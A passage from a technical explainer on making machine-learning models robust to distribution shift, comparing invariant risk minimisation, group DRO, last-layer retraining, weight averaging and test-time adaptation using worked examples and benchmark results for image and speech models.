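R_e is the average loss in setting e. If Φ keeps only the background, the best weight is 2.94 in country A and ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85 in country B, so no single classifier is best in both. Keeping both cues causes the same conflict. If Φ keeps only the outline, the best weight is 1.39 in both countries, so the rule is allowed. Using this rule lowers average accuracy by 2.5 points in the training countries but raises accuracy by 75 points when the background reverses.

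Enforcing the condition exactly would mean solving one optimisation problem inside another. The practical version replaces it with a penalty:

min over Φ of Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ outputs the final score and w is a single number that scales it. If the rule is the best one for a setting, scaling its scores can't reduce the loss there, so the slope is zero. For the pooled rule, the slope is −0.095 in country A, where larger scores would lower the loss, and +0.095 in country B, where smaller ones would. The squared slopes add up to 0.018. The pooled rule's total loss over the two countries is 0.70, compared with 1.00 for the outline rule, so the outline rule has the lower penalized loss only if λ is above about 17. Choosing λ turns out to be a serious difficulty.

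### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) lowers the loss of whichever group currently does worst:

min over w of max over groups g of R_g(w)

Suppose the groups are cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Relying on the background helps two of these groups and hurts the other two, so accuracy on the worst group is highest when the network ignores the background. Accuracy is then again 80% in every group.

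The choice of groups matters a great deal. If the groups are the two countries, training concentrates on country B, where the loss is higher. The network then relies on the outline, but only because the outline is the better cue there. If the background were 85% reliable in country B, the network would rely on it instead and fail when the background's link to the label reversed. Arjovsky and colleagues proved more generally that, under some technical conditions, training for the worst setting leads to a rule that ordinary training could also have reached by giving the settings different weights.

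In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested group DRO on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting birds from photographs onto other backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. The table shows percent accuracy on new pictures.

| Training settings | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
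|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong weight decay | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Stopped early | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

A large network can memorise the 56 pictures. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to improve. On a collection of celebrity faces, where the rare group was blond men, group DRO with the usual settings got 41.1% of that group right, the same as ordinary training. It helped only when Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorising with strong weight decay or a short training run, which raised its accuracy on blond men to between 86% and 89%.

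The bottom row of the table exaggerates the benefit of group DRO, because early stopping severely reduced ordinary training's accuracy on the rare group. The gain over the best ordinary result, 60.0%, is still large, at 26 points. Group DRO needs a group label for every training picture, so someone must already suspect that the background is causing errors and record it for all 4,795 pictures.

### Ordinary training, carefully tuned

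These methods performed much worse in a broad comparison. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, which tests ordinary training and eight alternatives on seven image collections, including the camera-trap pictures. Each test excludes one setting from training, such as a camera location or a drawing style, and measures accuracy on that setting. The study involved training 45,900 networks.

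With every method tuned on held-out pictures from the training settings, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy in DomainBed, invariant risk minimisation 66.0%, group DRO 65.5%, and the best alternative 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average with any of the tuning methods. On DomainNet, one of the larger collections, group DRO was clearly worse than ordinary training, with 33.7% against 41.2%. But DomainBed used the settings as groups because nobody had labelled the accompanying cues, so this was not the version of group DRO that worked on Waterbirds.

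Ordinary training also beat the best published results for newer methods on four of the collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that their larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning explain this result, and that some of the competing methods might improve with the same changes. Earlier papers had apparently compared new methods with a weak version of ordinary training.

In Colored MNIST, the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label to a different degree in each setting. Invariant risk minimisation suits this task well, yet it scored 51.8%, while ordinary training scored 52.0%. Tuning both methods on labelled pictures from the test setting raised the scores to 70.2% for invariant risk minimisation and 58.5% for ordinary training, but a user would not normally have such pictures.

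The two-country example suggests why tuning matters. On new pictures from the two countries, the pooled rule gets 82.5% right and the outline rule 80%, so anyone who picks λ by accuracy on such pictures will pick a value that makes the model rely mainly on the background. Leaving out one country at a time would not help much either, because one remaining country is not enough to reveal that the background's reliability varies.

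The theory behind invariant risk minimisation is also limited. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the original guarantee covers only linear models, and only if the training settings are diverse enough. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski showed in 2020 that with nonlinear models the method can fail badly unless the test data resemble the training data, even though it was designed for test data that differ.

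Later comparisons had somewhat better results overall, but they didn't favor any single training objective. In 2021, Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 networks with 19 methods. Augmentation and pre-training on other data often gave large gains over ordinary training, but the best method differed from one shift to another. In 2024, Teterwak and colleagues tested recent methods on the DomainBed collections, using networks pre-trained on web pictures. The methods did very well on pictures that the pre-trained network could already match to the category's name, but all of them struggled on the rest. Much of the progress since 2020 therefore seems to come from the web data.

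### Changing a network that is already trained

Last-layer retraining avoids the expense of retraining a large network from scratch by assuming that most of a brittle network is worth keeping. The engineer freezes every layer except the last, then refits that layer on a small set of examples in which the cue that accompanied the label in the original training data no longer predicts it.

In the two-country example, the earlier layers already measure the outline and the background, and the last layer combines them with weights of 1.39 and 1.55. For a few hundred pictures in which half the cows and half the camels stand on grass, the best weight for the background is ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, while the outline's stays at 1.39. Changing only the background's weight lets the network get 80% right everywhere.

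Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson showed in 2022 that retraining the last layer works on real networks too. On Waterbirds, it raised accuracy on the worst group from about 75% to about 93%, at least matching group DRO. On ImageNet networks, it reduced reliance on backgrounds and textures after only minutes of training on a single GPU. Someone still has to know which cue is misleading and collect a small, balanced set of examples. Retraining the last layer also can't recover the core cue if the earlier layers have not kept it.

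Fine-tuning, which continues training all the layers on new examples, can make a model less robust to inputs unlike its training data. OpenAI's adaptation of CLIP to ImageNet, for example, raised accuracy on ImageNet but not on the shifted tests. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues found that across ten distribution shifts, full fine-tuning was 2 percentage points more accurate than training only the last layer on familiar data, but 7 points less accurate on shifted data.

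This can happen in a tiny network with two inputs. The input x₁ measures an animal's shape in photographs and x₂ measures its shape in sketches, so x₂ is zero for every photograph and x₁ is zero for every sketch. The pre-trained network computes h = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂, with u₁ = u₂ = 1. A new last layer computes the score v · h, with v starting at 0. The correct score is 1 when the shape measure is 1.

Training only v on photographs gives v = 1, and the score is then right for sketches as well. If training changes all the weights, gradient descent with small steps raises v and u₁ together until v · u₁ = 1, at v = 0.79 and u₁ = 1.27. It never changes u₂, because x₂ is zero in every training picture. Photographs now get the right score of 1, but sketches get 0.79, because the last layer has adjusted to a feature that grew for photographs but not for sketches.

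The example also suggests a fix, which Kumar and colleagues tested. Training the last layer first and then the whole network should change the early layers less. This method scored 1 point higher than full fine-tuning on familiar data and 10 points higher on shifted data.

Another option is to average the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

w = (1 − α) · w_old + α · w_new

Wortsman and colleagues tried this with CLIP in 2021. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning and other earlier methods, the averaged network was 4 to 6 points more accurate on five shifted versions of ImageNet and 1.6 points more accurate on ImageNet itself. Setting α to 0.5 usually worked well, so α needed little tuning. The average is a single network of the usual size and speed. But the method only preserves robustness that the old network already had. It also needs two networks that started from the same weights,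 because corresponding units in separately trained networks usually have different functions.

Averaging weights within a single training run can also help. In 2021, Cha and colleagues averaged the weights from many stages of a run and beat the previous best results on five DomainBed collections by an average of 1.6 points. The gain is small, but larger than any method in the original comparison achieved over ordinary training.

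### Adapting while the system is in use

Test-time adaptation changes the network, or the way it reaches its answer, as new inputs arrive. It has no right answers to learn from, so it needs some substitute. Many methods use the entropy of the network's probabilities, which is high when the network is undecided:

H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

Lowering H makes the network more confident, but not necessarily correct. With two categories, let z be the log-odds and p the probability of one of them. A gradient descent step on H changes z by η · z · p(1 − p), which always has the same sign as z. The cow on sand in the original example had log-odds of −1.6, so the step would make the network more certain that the cow is a camel. If the update acted on each picture's score separately, it could never correct a mistake. It can help only because many pictures, or several altered copies of one picture, share the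 same weights, so updates from clear cases can also correct doubtful ones.

Huang, Chen and colleagues compared more than 20 methods for adapting CLIP in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026). The table gives the average accuracy of some of these methods, in percent. The ImageNet variants include sketches and other renditions, and the specialised collections cover subjects such as flowers, aircraft and satellite pictures.

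| Method | What it adjusts | ImageNet variants | Specialised collections | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 57.2 | 63.8 | 25.5 |
| TPT | The text prompt | 59.9 | 65.0 | 25.6 |
| TPS | The numbers that represent each category | 63.0 | 65.2 | 27.4 |
| OnZeta | A running estimate of how common each category is | 59.9 | 69.4 | 29.4 |
| DeYO | Layers that rescale the network's internal numbers | 57.9 | 64.3 | 35.0 |

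The best method depends on the shift. DeYO gains almost ten points on corrupted pictures, whose noise and blur change the typical size of the network's internal numbers, but less than one point on the other pictures. OnZeta does best on the specialised collections, probably because it can use earlier pictures to estimate which categories are common there. On corrupted pictures, none of the methods comes close to the 66.7% accuracy that CLIP reaches on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

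Extra computation brought limited gains. Increasing TPT's updates from 1 to 20 per picture raised its accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% in one test, but took about 15 times as long. Keeping a single update but giving it more altered copies of each picture raised accuracy nearly as much. TPT took 0.35 seconds per picture, while most methods that do not change the weights took 0.10 to 0.15. Memory use ranged from 0.75 gibibytes for plain CLIP to 8.5 for a method that adjusts both of CLIP's networks, with TPT at 3.8.

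Adaptation can also make a model much less accurate. Two of the methods lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C from 25.5% to about 4%. One of them, R-TPT, was designed for adversarial examples. TPT normally restores the original prompt after every picture. When Huang and colleagues let its updates accumulate instead, accuracy was good for the first 500 pictures, fell below 10% within the first 2,000, and ended at about 3%. The accumulated updates preserved early mistakes, which made later mistakes more likely.

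Speech recognisers have the same problem with confident mistakes. Fang, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards*, tested adaptation on the smallest version of Whisper. On the 100 recordings with added noise where the model was most confident, its word error rate was 83.6%, much higher than on the noisy recordings as a whole. SUTA, an adaptation method that relies on the recogniser's own confidence, raised this to 122.4%.

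Their alternative takes its feedback from CLAP, a separate network trained on sounds paired with text descriptions. Whisper produces several versions of the transcript, and CLAP scores how well each one fits the recording. The program then adjusts Whisper's weights to make the versions with above-average scores more probable, transcribes the recording again, and restores the original weights. The error rate on those 100 recordings fell to 45.2%. The next table gives average error rates over eight kinds of background noise at an SNR of 10 decibels and over six groups of non-native speakers.

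| Method | Background noise | Non-native accents | Seconds per recording (noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 32.7 | 32.1 | not reported |
| SUTA | 32.3 | 32.6 | 1.69 |
| SGEM | 30.2 | 31.4 | 0.78 |
| Feedback from CLAP | 28.6 | 28.2 | 0.72 |

SUTA's results vary widely around the average. It lowered the error rate from 40.8% to 33.8% for noise from neighbours, but raised it from 39.4% to 43.5% for a copying machine. Feedback from CLAP improved the result for all eight noises. For accents, it helped Arabic speakers most (from 32.7% to 22.9%) and made results for Korean speakers very slightly worse.

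These gains come from the developers' own test of a recogniser with only 39 million weights. With a different kind of noise, the adapted version had a lower error rate than the next larger Whisper model without adaptation (36.7% against 40.3%), so the method can be a reasonable choice on a small device. The much larger Whisper models already have far lower error rates in noise, and they may gain less. CLAP also works mainly in English.

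### Choosing a remedy

The table lists the main uses and drawbacks of these methods. Engineers have several good options if they know exactly how the inputs will change, but few if they know nothing about the shift.

| Remedy | Shift it addresses | What the engineer needs beforehand | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Noise, echo, blur and similar distortions | A way to imitate the distortion, at least roughly | More training examples to process; possible losses on other shifts |
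| Invariant risk minimisation | Cues whose reliability varies between settings | Data from several different settings and a way to choose λ | Some familiar accuracy; no average gain over tuned ordinary training in DomainBed |
| Group DRO | Rare combinations, such as waterbirds on land | A group label for every training example | Labelling; often some average accuracy |
| Last-layer retraining | Misleading cues, if the network also measures the core cue | The misleading cue and a small balanced set of examples | Minutes of training |
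| Averaging old and new weights | Robustness lost in fine-tuning | The weights of a robust original network | Almost none |
| Test-time adaptation | Corruption, accents or new categories, depending on the method | The likely kind of shift, but no labels | Extra time and memory for each input; a risk of collapse if errors accumulate |
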